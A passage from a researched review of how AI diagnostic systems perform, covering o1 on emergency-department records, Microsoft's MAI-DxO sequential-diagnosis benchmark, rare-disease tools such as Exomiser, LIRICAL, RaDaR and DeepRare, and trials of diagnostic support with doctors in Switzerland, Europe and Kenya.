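For a second check, Brodeur and colleagues used six of the 105 cases on which Berner and colleagues tested four diagnostic programs in 1994. The results of that earlier test appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the cases have stayed private so that they remain usable as a test. The model had to name three possible diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose one and propose next steps, and doctors marked the whole answer.

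Its median score was 97%. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored 92% and doctors with their usual reference works had scored 74%. Its estimated lead over those doctors was 20.2 percentage points, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the difference just missed statistical significance. The advantage over GPT-4 was small and could easily be chance. Still, high scores on unpublished cases make it unlikely that memorised articles fully explain its performance.

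A system can write up its reasoning much better than a doctor without being clearly safer. The model was far better at writing up its reasoning than GPT-4, senior doctors and doctors in training, with a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers against 28 of 80 for senior doctors. In 18 teaching cases, the researchers also gave it only what a nurse would record at triage. Its list included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the figure for GPT-4 or either group of doctors.

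### Seventy-six emergency patients

The part of the study closest to practice used the records of 76 patients, drawn at random from a two-week period, from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers gave the text available at three moments to o1, the older model GPT-4o and two internal-medicine doctors. Each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who or what had written them. Software had put all the lists in the same format, and the scorers could rarely tell the models' lists from the doctors'.

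| Information available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

(Each figure is the number of patients, out of 76, for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.)

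The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. The records had not been edited for the test, which addresses one common complaint about published cases. However, the doctors had to form an opinion from text alone, which suits an LLM, and could not see, examine or question the patient. There were only two doctors, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and their results differed from each other by up to nine percentage points.

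The later rows call for further caution because, according to the preprint, the records at those stages included the treating doctors' reasoning and, on admission, their assessment and plan. So o1 and the two doctors it was compared with were partly reading the conclusions of people who had examined the patient. The triage notes had less of this, though they did include the nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

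All 76 patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment didn't test how often o1 would suggest a serious disease for someone who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues call it a proof of concept and ask for trials in real care. They add that emergency decisions are often about where to send a patient and what to do immediately, rather than the exact diagnosis. The preprint's title described the model's performance as "superhuman", but the published title doesn't use the word.

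### Having to ask the questions

Almost every test described so far gave the system a finished summary of the case, as the blinded test of MYCIN's prescriptions did. Dominic King, the doctor who runs Microsoft's AI health unit, said in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team built a test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), in which the system has to gather the information itself.

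The benchmark uses 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask a question, order a test or commit to one final diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full article and releases only what the player asks for. At first it answered "Not Available" when a test was not in the article, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so it now invents a plausible result. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another LLM marks the final answer on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also add up the cost of the tests at one American health system's prices, plus $300 for each visit.

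Microsoft's own system is MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks for errors. The roles debate before each step. MAI-DxO has no stored disease profiles and no rules that decide the diagnosis, so it is not a hybrid system in the sense used here. A doctor can read the debate, but the same model writes all of it, and it may be no more faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis than an ordinary LLM's explanation.

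In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause and ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, then gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO, using the same model, included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes and checked for hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

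Over all 304 cases, the five-part arrangement saved more money than it added accuracy:

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 most recent cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, tight budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

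Most of the accuracy came from o3. A single panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy by about three percentage points, which was not a significant gain. Weaker models gained more. The programs did slightly better on the 56 recent cases than on the rest, so the doctors' smaller set of cases does not explain the doctors' low score.

The restrictions on the doctors explain more of it. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from search engines, LLMs and every other online source of medical information, mainly because the journal's articles, which contain the answers, are online. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case.

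Microsoft relaxed that ban for the version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Looking things up raised the doctors' score by more than half and reduced MAI-DxO's advantage from the "four times" in the 2025 paper's abstract to a little over twice. The gap is still very large, but it is between a program and a generalist working alone. Neither version tested a team of specialists, DXplain, or any other curated system.

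The *Science* version also added emergency cases that were more typical, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. These cases came from anonymised hospital records, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues say in *SDBench* resemble discharge summaries. The new set partly answers the objection that a program might be good only at medical puzzles.

The 304 journal cases cannot show how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm because, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. A program that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not be penalized on this test, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for scans and biopsies. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which doctors will independently assess real patients who use MAI-DxO, many of whom will have nothing seriously wrong.

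## Rare genetic diseases: Exomiser and language models

Rare diseases are difficult for both kinds of system. DXplain tended to rank them too low when the findings were vague, and an LLM may have seen only a few case reports about each one during training. Curated systems built for genetic diseases have an advantage, because a curator can write a profile from only a few published patients. Exomiser uses a vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The version used in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) had profiles for 8,297 diseases, fewer than the 10,000 or more known rare diseases, though some of those are not genetic. Patients often wait five to seven years for a diagnosis, so even a program that is usually wrong could help if it sometimes suggested the right disease early.

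### How Exomiser and LIRICAL rank diseases

Exomiser and LIRICAL, another program for the same job, are knowledge-based diagnostic systems. The HPO terms they use run from general to specific. For example, a polar cataract is a kind of cataract, which is a kind of lens abnormality. This hierarchy lets the programs count a partial match when a doctor and a profile describe the same problem in different detail.

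Without genome data, Exomiser works roughly like this:

1. It takes one of the patient's terms and finds the most similar term in a disease's profile. Two terms that are both kinds of cataract count as more similar than two that are merely both eye abnormalities, because fewer diseases involve cataracts.
2. It does the same for the patient's other terms, then combines the best match with the average match.
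3. It divides the result by the score a perfect match would get.
4. It repeats this for every disease and sorts the diseases by score.

The score measures resemblance and is not a probability. LIRICAL does estimate a probability for each disease, as *Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants* explains. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the patient's features, as in Heckerman's reading of MYCIN's certainty factors. If p is the probability of the disease before anyone considers the features, and LR is the product of the ratios, the probability afterwards is

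p × LR / (1 − p + p × LR)

Suppose a patient has abnormal nails and sparse hair. LIRICAL starts by treating all 8,297 diseases as equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.012%.

1. LIRICAL's documentation gives a sample ratio of 84.767 for abnormal nails. This alone raises the probability of the disease to 1.0%.
2. Suppose sparse hair occurs in 60% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. Its ratio is 60/2, or 30.
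3. The two ratios multiply to 2,543, which raises the probability to 23%.

Features the doctor looked for and did not find also affect the probability. If 90% of people with the disease had a third feature, compared with 5% of others, its absence would have a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The probability would fall from 23% to 3%.

A doctor can follow all of this, because LIRICAL's report has a bar for each feature that shows how much it contributed. But the numbers behind the bars depend on rough assumptions. LIRICAL multiplies the ratios as if the features were independent, which was also a problem for MYCIN. If the database doesn't record how often a feature occurs in a disease, LIRICAL assumes that every patient with the disease has it. It also has to estimate a frequency when a doctor's term is more specific than the profile's. In an example from the Jackson Laboratory, a profile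 lists fainting in 72% of patients and the doctor enters one of three specific kinds of fainting. LIRICAL divides 72% by three and uses 24%, whether or not the three kinds are equally common.

Treating all diseases as equally likely stops the more common ones from outranking the rest just because they are common, but it ignores what the doctor already suspects. Beckwith and colleagues wrote an extension that lets the doctor raise the starting probability of a whole group, such as skeletal diseases. A sixfold increase would raise the 23% in the example to about 65%. The extension improved the ranking of the right disease in tests on 787 published cases, but the researchers always boosted a group that contained that disease. They warn that a wrong hunch could push the right disease down the ranking.

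### A comparison on 5,213 published cases

Reese and colleagues tested Exomiser and seven LLMs on 5,213 patients from published reports, who between them had 378 different genetic diseases. Curators had already coded each patient's features, using an average of 16 HPO terms. Exomiser received the terms without any genome data. For the LLMs, a program turned the same terms into a short description that also gave the patient's age and sex.

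| System | Ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best LLM | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical LLM | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser's developers were among the researchers, which is a reason for caution. However, the researchers used software to score the answers, partly because two doctors in an earlier study had agreed on only 66% of their scores for LLM answers. The software matched each answer to a standard list of diseases and accepted the name of a closely related group of diseases. It could not match about 5% of the LLMs' answers, so it may have missed a few correct diagnoses, but not enough to explain the gap of 22 percentage points in how often the correct diagnosis appeared in the top ten.

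The input probably mattered more. Exomiser is designed for lists of HPO terms, whereas LLMs are trained mostly on ordinary prose, and these LLMs were not given the original case reports. Reese and colleagues also did little to tune the prompts. However, the LLMs may have been trained on some of the reports. The curated profiles also come from published patients, so some may be based on the same reports.

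The test gives little evidence about coverage, because its 378 diseases are under 5% of those with HPO profiles, and each had enough published detail for a curator to code. Even among these diseases, Exomiser left the right one out of its top ten in 41.5% of cases.

### Language models that learn from curated knowledge

Since o1-preview came out, researchers have built LLMs specifically for rare diseases. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, trained one called RareSeek-R1 on 48,852 hospital records, along with textbooks, guidelines and case reports. On Reese's cases, it ranked the right disease first 21.0% of the time from coded features, behind Exomiser's 27.0%. It reached 41.4% when it could also look up curated links between features, diseases, genes and variants, which is the sort of knowledge Exomiser already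 had.

On the same cases, Exomiser scored 27.0% in Yang's study and 35.5% in Reese's. This may be because Yang's main analysis required an exact match to a disease code, while Reese's accepted broader names. The 8.5-point difference is larger than the gap between Exomiser and RareSeek-R1 without the lookup, so scores from different studies should be compared cautiously.

RaDaR, a more recent model, learned from curated knowledge during training. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 invented ones (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). To invent a patient, a program drew features from a disease's curated profile according to how often they occur, made some vaguer, added a few from similar diseases and sometimes dropped others. GPT-4o wrote these up as a case without being given the disease's name,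 then corrected the case after being given it.

The invented patients helped most with diseases for which real cases were scarce. Published cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the invented cases raised this to 32.8%. In a smaller test model, they improved accuracy on these diseases by about seven percentage points. But nearly 2,000 rare diseases were still missing from the training data because nobody had recorded which features go with them. The small model improved somewhat even on diseases for which it had no invented cases, so an LLM is not strictly limited to curated profiles as Exomiser is, though it still depends on somebody having described the disease.

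Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR had a top-5 accuracy of 48.2% on Reese's cases and beat all the curated programs they ran, including Exomiser. That figure is not comparable with Exomiser's top-1 accuracy of 35.5%. Reese and colleagues give no top-5 figure for Exomiser, but it must lie between the 46.3% for the top three and the 58.5% for the top ten. If each extra place on the list added no more correct diagnoses than the one before, it was at least 49.8%. On that estimate, RaDaR was roughly level with Exomiser as Reese ran it, though the two studies may have scored answers differently.

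RaDaR's lead over o1-preview is clearer, because o1-preview found the right disease in only 36.8% of cases, even with ten guesses. On RareBench, another set of coded cases, RaDaR put the right disease in its top five more often than any of the curated programs, but LIRICAL ranked it first more often than any LLM. Chen and colleagues can't rule out that RaDaR had seen some of the published cases during training.

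### What coding leaves out

The results look very different when an LLM reads a hospital's own notes. Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR the full notes of patients from three Chinese hospitals, then only the HPO terms that software had extracted from those notes.

| Hospital | Patients | Top-5 accuracy, full notes | Top-5 accuracy, coded features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
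| Xuanwu Hospital | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing Hospital | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% |

Yang and colleagues found an even larger drop with RareSeek-R1. On 4,306 hospital records, it ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when given full notes, 47.5% when given only the patient's main complaint in words, and 19.2% when given coded features. Exomiser scored 5.7% with automatically coded features, far below its score on Reese's carefully coded cases.

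Some of this loss comes from bad coding, in which software misses a feature, chooses the wrong term or codes something irrelevant. To measure the effect of irrelevant terms, Yang and colleagues kept only the extracted features that appeared in the profile of the patient's actual disease. Among patients with more than four such features, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. This filtering requires knowing the diagnosis, so it can't be used on undiagnosed patients. More than half the patients had at most one matching feature, and for them the filtering didn't help.

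Other information has no HPO term. The vocabulary describes abnormalities, so it has few terms for how an illness developed, what the patient was exposed to or which treatments worked. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that RareSeek-R1 wrote for its correct diagnoses. In the median case, 23.1% of the evidence it cited had no matching HPO term. The largest groups of unmatched evidence were imaging findings and treatments or procedures. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, so these results are only a rough guide to what information it used.

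Full notes can also contain part of the answer. Yang cites the drug sildenafil as useful evidence that has no HPO term, because it points to high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. But a patient taking sildenafil for this has probably already been diagnosed with it. Chen and colleagues cut each record off before the first mention of the diagnosis, but the remaining text could still reflect what the doctors suspected. Both models also learned mainly from prose, so a bare list of terms would have been unfamiliar to them. The drop from 66.9% to 35.1% therefore overstates what a good human coder would lose. It is still a good reason to be cautious about feeding hospital notes through automatic coding into a curated system, which some people hope will save doctors typing.

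### RaDaR in a trial with doctors

Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to see whether RaDaR helped doctors. They recruited 84 doctors in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology from 28 hospitals, and 76 finished. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases of rare disease unaided, then tried the same cases again. On the second attempt, both groups could search the internet, but one could also use RaDaR while the other could not use an LLM.

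| | Internet search (40 doctors) | Internet search and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR's advantage was 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), and using it took the doctors no extra time. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than any benchmark score, because the doctors had to recognise the right diagnosis as well as receive it. However, they worked on written cases, all of rare diseases, from a hospital whose records the researchers had also used to test RaDaR. The researchers counted "closely related" diagnoses as correct and left out the eight doctors who did not finish. Nobody used Exomiser or LIRICAL, so the trial cannot show whether a curated program would have helped as much.

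The last row of the table is worrying because doctors with RaDaR were wrong less often but were much more likely to be confident when they were wrong. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one, which is especially harmful for patients who have already waited years.

In a separate study of old records, Chen and colleagues tested whether RaDaR could have suggested the diagnosis sooner. They gave it the notes of 113 patients, adding one visit at a time, and let it list up to ten diseases. For 61% of the patients, it listed the final diagnosis at an earlier visit than the one where doctors first recorded suspecting it. The average gain was 1.9 months. These patients had been ill for an average of 40 months before they reached the hospitals, so using RaDaR earlier might save more time. But all of them turned out to have a rare disease, and the study didn't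 measure how many needless tests the other suggestions would have caused.

### DeepRare: an LLM that consults curated programs

DeepRare combines an LLM with curated programs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe how it works, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026:

1. An LLM extracts the patient's features from the notes, and software matches them to HPO terms.
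2. DeepRare searches the web, medical databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. It also runs two curated or case-matching programs on the HPO terms, and runs Exomiser if it has genome data.
3. A central LLM reads all the results, along with the original notes, and proposes a list of diseases.
4. It looks up each disease and checks it against the patient. If it rejects them all, it searches again more widely.
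5. It writes reasons for each remaining disease, with links to its sources.

Researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, and searching the web lets the LLM read about them without retraining. DeepRare is a kind of hybrid, but unlike Feldman's hybrid with DXplain, it leaves the final decision to an LLM. A doctor can see what each program suggested but cannot inspect a fixed rule for how the LLM weighed the suggestions.

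DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases on coded features, averaged over several datasets. The next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, did so in 33.4%. DeepRare's results ranged from 78% on 40 cases drawn from research papers to 29% on 1,875 hospital patients in Boston. Zhao and colleagues did not test Exomiser on coded features alone, so DeepRare's 57.2% can't be compared directly with Exomiser's 35.5% on Reese's cases.

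Another test compared DeepRare with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 patients from a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases and the doctors in 54.6%. Both received only coded features. Coding leaves out so much that the doctors might have done considerably better if they had read the notes or seen the patients.

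The abstract reports that experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning, but that figure is the share of its references that ten doctors judged reliable and relevant to the diagnosis. Some of the references that failed were web addresses DeepRare had made up. Good references let a doctor check a diagnosis against the literature, but they don't show that the stated reasons led to the diagnosis.

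Zhao and colleagues examined 200 cases in which DeepRare's top five did not include the right disease. In 41% it had given too much weight to some features and too little to others, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that looks very similar. Unlike DXplain, DeepRare has no single weight that its developers could correct.

Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on patients from their own three hospitals, where its top-5 accuracy was between 21 and 35 percentage points below RaDaR's. They attribute part of the gap to poor feature extraction. But they tested a somewhat weakened version of DeepRare, because one of its programs was offline and they couldn't access about a quarter of its case bank.

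### What genome data add

Doctors who suspect a genetic disease often order exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of the patient's DNA. The result can list thousands of variants, most of them harmless, and Exomiser is built to narrow the list. Reese and colleagues cite results from 4,877 solved cases in Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, where Exomiser ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases and in the top ten in 93.6%. The 82.6% is much higher than the 35.5% in Reese's own study, though the patients were different and naming a gene is not quite the same as naming a disease.

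LIRICAL can also use genetic evidence. As *CAVaLRi* explains, LIRICAL multiplies the likelihood ratio for the variant by the ratio for the features. For the example patient with abnormal nails and sparse hair, a variant with a ratio of 100 would raise the probability from 23% to 97%.

LLM-based systems gain a great deal too:

| System and patients | Disease ranked first, without genome data | Disease ranked first, with genome data |
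|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, 168 patients in Shanghai | 39.9% | 69.1% |
| Exomiser, same patients | not given | 55.9% |
| DeepRare, 162 patients in Hunan | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| Exomiser, same patients | not given | 58.0% |
| RareSeek-R1 with curated links, 147 patients | 33.2% | 77.0% |
| Exomiser, same patients | 12.9% | 40.8% |

DeepRare's lead in Hunan amounts to nine patients, which could be chance. DeepRare also runs Exomiser as one of its steps, so these figures show what an LLM adds to Exomiser, not what an LLM could do in its place. RareSeek-R1 had the advantage of reading full notes, while Exomiser depended on automatic coding. RareSeek-R1 also received variants that other software had already picked out as likely causes.

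Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LA-MARRVEL*, found that LLMs working alone ranked the right gene first in about 12% to 15% of cases, compared with about 50% for Exomiser and 31% for LIRICAL. When they used a conventional program to shorten the list and gave an LLM the top 100 genes with curated descriptions of the related diseases, the right gene ranked first in about 78% of cases. However, the LLM moved the right gene down for 20 of the 229 patients for whom the conventional program had ranked it first.

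A newer general-purpose LLM did better but still trailed a combined system. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RareCollab*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the features of 119 patients and a shortlist of about 44 genes each, and it ranked the right gene first in 33%. RareCollab, which uses a much smaller LLM to assess DNA, RNA and curated evidence separately, ranked it first in 62%. Exomiser trailed RareCollab by 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on how many of the top-ranked genes were counted. However, two runs of RareCollab would disagree about whether the right gene came first for 9.3% of patients on average. They would disagree about whether it was in the top ten for only 2.0%, which may be stable enough if a geneticist reviews all ten.

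Almost all of these tests used patients whose diagnosis was already known, so they left out people whose disease no system can find. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients with long-unexplained illnesses, offers a harder test. According to VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten 'diagnostic odyssey' for patients with rare diseases* (2025), LLMs found the diagnosis for 13.3% and 10.0% of its patients, compared with a historical rate of 5.6% for clinical review. Researchers have since used an LLM to search for leads in unsolved cases. Labmedica's *AI reasoning model generates diagnostic leads for unresolved rare disease cases* notes that people reviewed every result and a laboratory confirmed it, but that the study didn't measure how much work the false leads caused.

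## Trials of diagnostic support in the hands of doctors

A diagnostic program helps a patient only if the doctor consults it, notices the right suggestion and acts on it. RaDaR's trial tested this with written cases of rare disease. Trials with real patients are scarcer. Two recent ones, of Isabel Pro in Switzerland and of an LLM in Kenya, found no clear difference in patients' outcomes.

### Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments

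Isabel Pro, the commercial system that matches a doctor's words to medical documents, had looked like a good candidate for a trial. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled studies of 11 programs that predate LLMs. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere on Isabel's list in 89% of cases, compared with 70% for all the programs together. (Later results were less flattering. In *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, Isabel and a rival program found the experts' diagnosis in only about half of the test cases.)

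*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes the DDX-BRO trial. From June 2022 to June 2023, four emergency departments switched between periods with Isabel Pro and periods of usual care, in random order. The analysis covered 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness. The researchers chose these problems because they have many possible causes, so a list of suggestions should be especially useful.

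During Isabel Pro periods, a nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) took the history, examined the patient, typed in the signs and symptoms that seemed relevant and received a list of possible diagnoses. The nurses urged residents to use the program before ordering tests, because doctors tend to settle on an explanation early. They reminded them at least twice if necessary. Residents skipped the program for only 40 of the 559 patients. In both kinds of period, the resident also discussed every patient with a senior doctor.

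The main outcome was a warning sign of poor diagnosis. Hautz and colleagues counted a patient as having one if any of four things happened:

| Event within 14 days, unless stated | Isabel Pro (559 patients) | Usual care (645 patients) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 100 (18%) | 119 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Unscheduled medical care | 67 (12%) | 68 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
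| Change of diagnosis | 41 (7%) | 60 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours | 0 | 1 | not given |
| Death | 2 | 3 | not given |

An odds ratio below 1 favours Isabel Pro. Costs and the use of scans were also similar in the two groups.

The trial could reliably detect only a large benefit. Hautz and colleagues expected a warning sign in 12% of patients under usual care, and recruited enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. Applying the confidence interval to the 18% they saw gives a possible range for the true effect from about five percentage points fewer warning signs to about four points more.

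Patients also return to hospital for many reasons other than a wrong diagnosis, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect. To check the measure, senior emergency doctors reviewed the full records of 100 patients. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients with a warning sign and 4% of the others. If these rates held across the trial, about 10 in every 100 patients had both a warning sign and a missed opportunity. Isabel Pro would have had to help doctors reach the right diagnosis in about half of those patients to lower the main outcome by five percentage points.

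Two of the secondary results were statistically significant, one against Isabel Pro and one in its favor. More patients in the Isabel Pro group sought unscheduled care within seven days (10% against 7%), though the gap had nearly closed by day 14. Among women, the diagnosis changed in 7% with Isabel Pro and 13% without, while men showed no benefit. The researchers suggest that women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose. The trial made many comparisons, so either result could easily be chance.

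### What the Swiss result means for rules

DDX-BRO tested Isabel Pro, a curated system without readable rules, so a resident who doubted a suggestion could not look up the rule behind it. Hautz and colleagues accept that a program that explained its suggestions might have had a different effect. But explanations would not have helped when the resident was already right or did not know about an important symptom.

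Other general-purpose tools have done no better in trials. Hautz and colleagues cite a Belgian trial with 10,663 patients, in which software suggested laboratory tests to family doctors, and an American trial with 1,902 patients, in which a program guided both diagnosis and treatment. Neither trial found a significant difference in diagnostic quality, a secondary outcome in both. They also cite a review of reviews in which decision support, mostly aimed at single diseases, improved diagnosis by 9.9%, so narrow tools may work better than broad ones.

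*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based system that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced in 2019–2020. Decision trees in the patient-record software reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time and had no comparison group, so the rules may account for only part of the rise. The rules also covered too few situations, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories and diagnosing patients. Penda went on to try an LLM.

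### Language models on written cases

In the best-known trial of doctors using an LLM, published in 2024, fifty doctors in the United States worked through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and one group could also use GPT-4. Graders gave points for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

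This result surprised people because the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a program that outscored them. But the scoring rewarded complete written reasoning, which an LLM produces easily and a doctor with about nine minutes per case may not. GPT-4's 16-point lead therefore does not mean that it found the right disease in 16% more patients. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

A later trial in Pakistan found a large benefit from access to an LLM. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 doctors completed the trial after being trained to use LLMs. Those given access to an LLM scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Both groups received the training, so the difference shows the effect of access among trained doctors, not the effect of the training. The Pakistani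 doctors also had much more room to improve than the Americans, who scored 74% without an LLM.

Averaged over many studies, LLMs improve doctors' diagnoses slightly. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 doctors. A 2026 update covered 42 studies and found an improvement of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The improvement is measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with an LLM would do better than about 59% of doctors without one.

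The older programs produced a similar gain. Riches and colleagues combined five studies in which doctors diagnosed cases, consulted a program and then revised their answers. The answers improved by 0.15 (interval 0.09 to 0.21) on a nearly identical scale. The two figures come from different kinds of study, so they cannot show which tools help more. They do suggest that a large rise in a program's accuracy need not raise its users' accuracy by as much. Most of the LLM studies were preprints or used simulated cases, so their average is weak evidence about patient outcomes.

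### Faster, but no more accurate

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based product certified for medical use in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each tried to diagnose three published cases, which were Cogan syndrome (which inflames the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis (which affects muscle and skin) and familial Mediterranean fever (an inherited disorder). About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. The doctors answered first without help and then with it. One group could use Prof. Valmed. The other could use anything except LLMs, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

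| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three choices, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures for doctors before they received help come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), which gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.99 for a correct first choice. The percentages are consistent with groups of 42 and 40 doctors. If those were the group sizes, each group went from 28 correct answers to 42. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant (P = 0.29), but the time saved was.

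Without a doctor, Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time and in its top three 47.6% of the time. The final diagnoses of doctors who used it were almost exactly as accurate. That would be expected if many of them copied its answers, but matching averages don't prove they did. The researchers' exploratory analysis found substantial over-reliance on the tool and found that doctors seldom ignored it when it was right.

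Doctors using Prof. Valmed also became more overconfident. Before using it, their confidence averaged 39% and they were right 22% of the time. Afterwards, their confidence averaged 57% and they were right 33% of the time, so the gap widened from 17 percentage points to 24. The control group was overconfident too.

Three cases are very few for judging a diagnostic tool. Prof. Valmed could have scored 33.3% by always solving one case and never solving the other two, and the result might have been very different with other diseases. The time savings are more likely to hold for other cases, because asking an LLM is usually quicker than searching. Whether saving time benefits patients depends partly on how much of that time doctors would otherwise have spent checking the answer.

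### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's LLM system, AI Consult, has been tested on a much larger scale, with real patients. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the notes and returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can open, or red for a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because clinicians find it hard to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

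Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, after Penda had randomly given half its clinicians AI Consult. Doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The study's other figures imply that roughly 29% of visits had a diagnostic error in that group, compared with 35% in the group without the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

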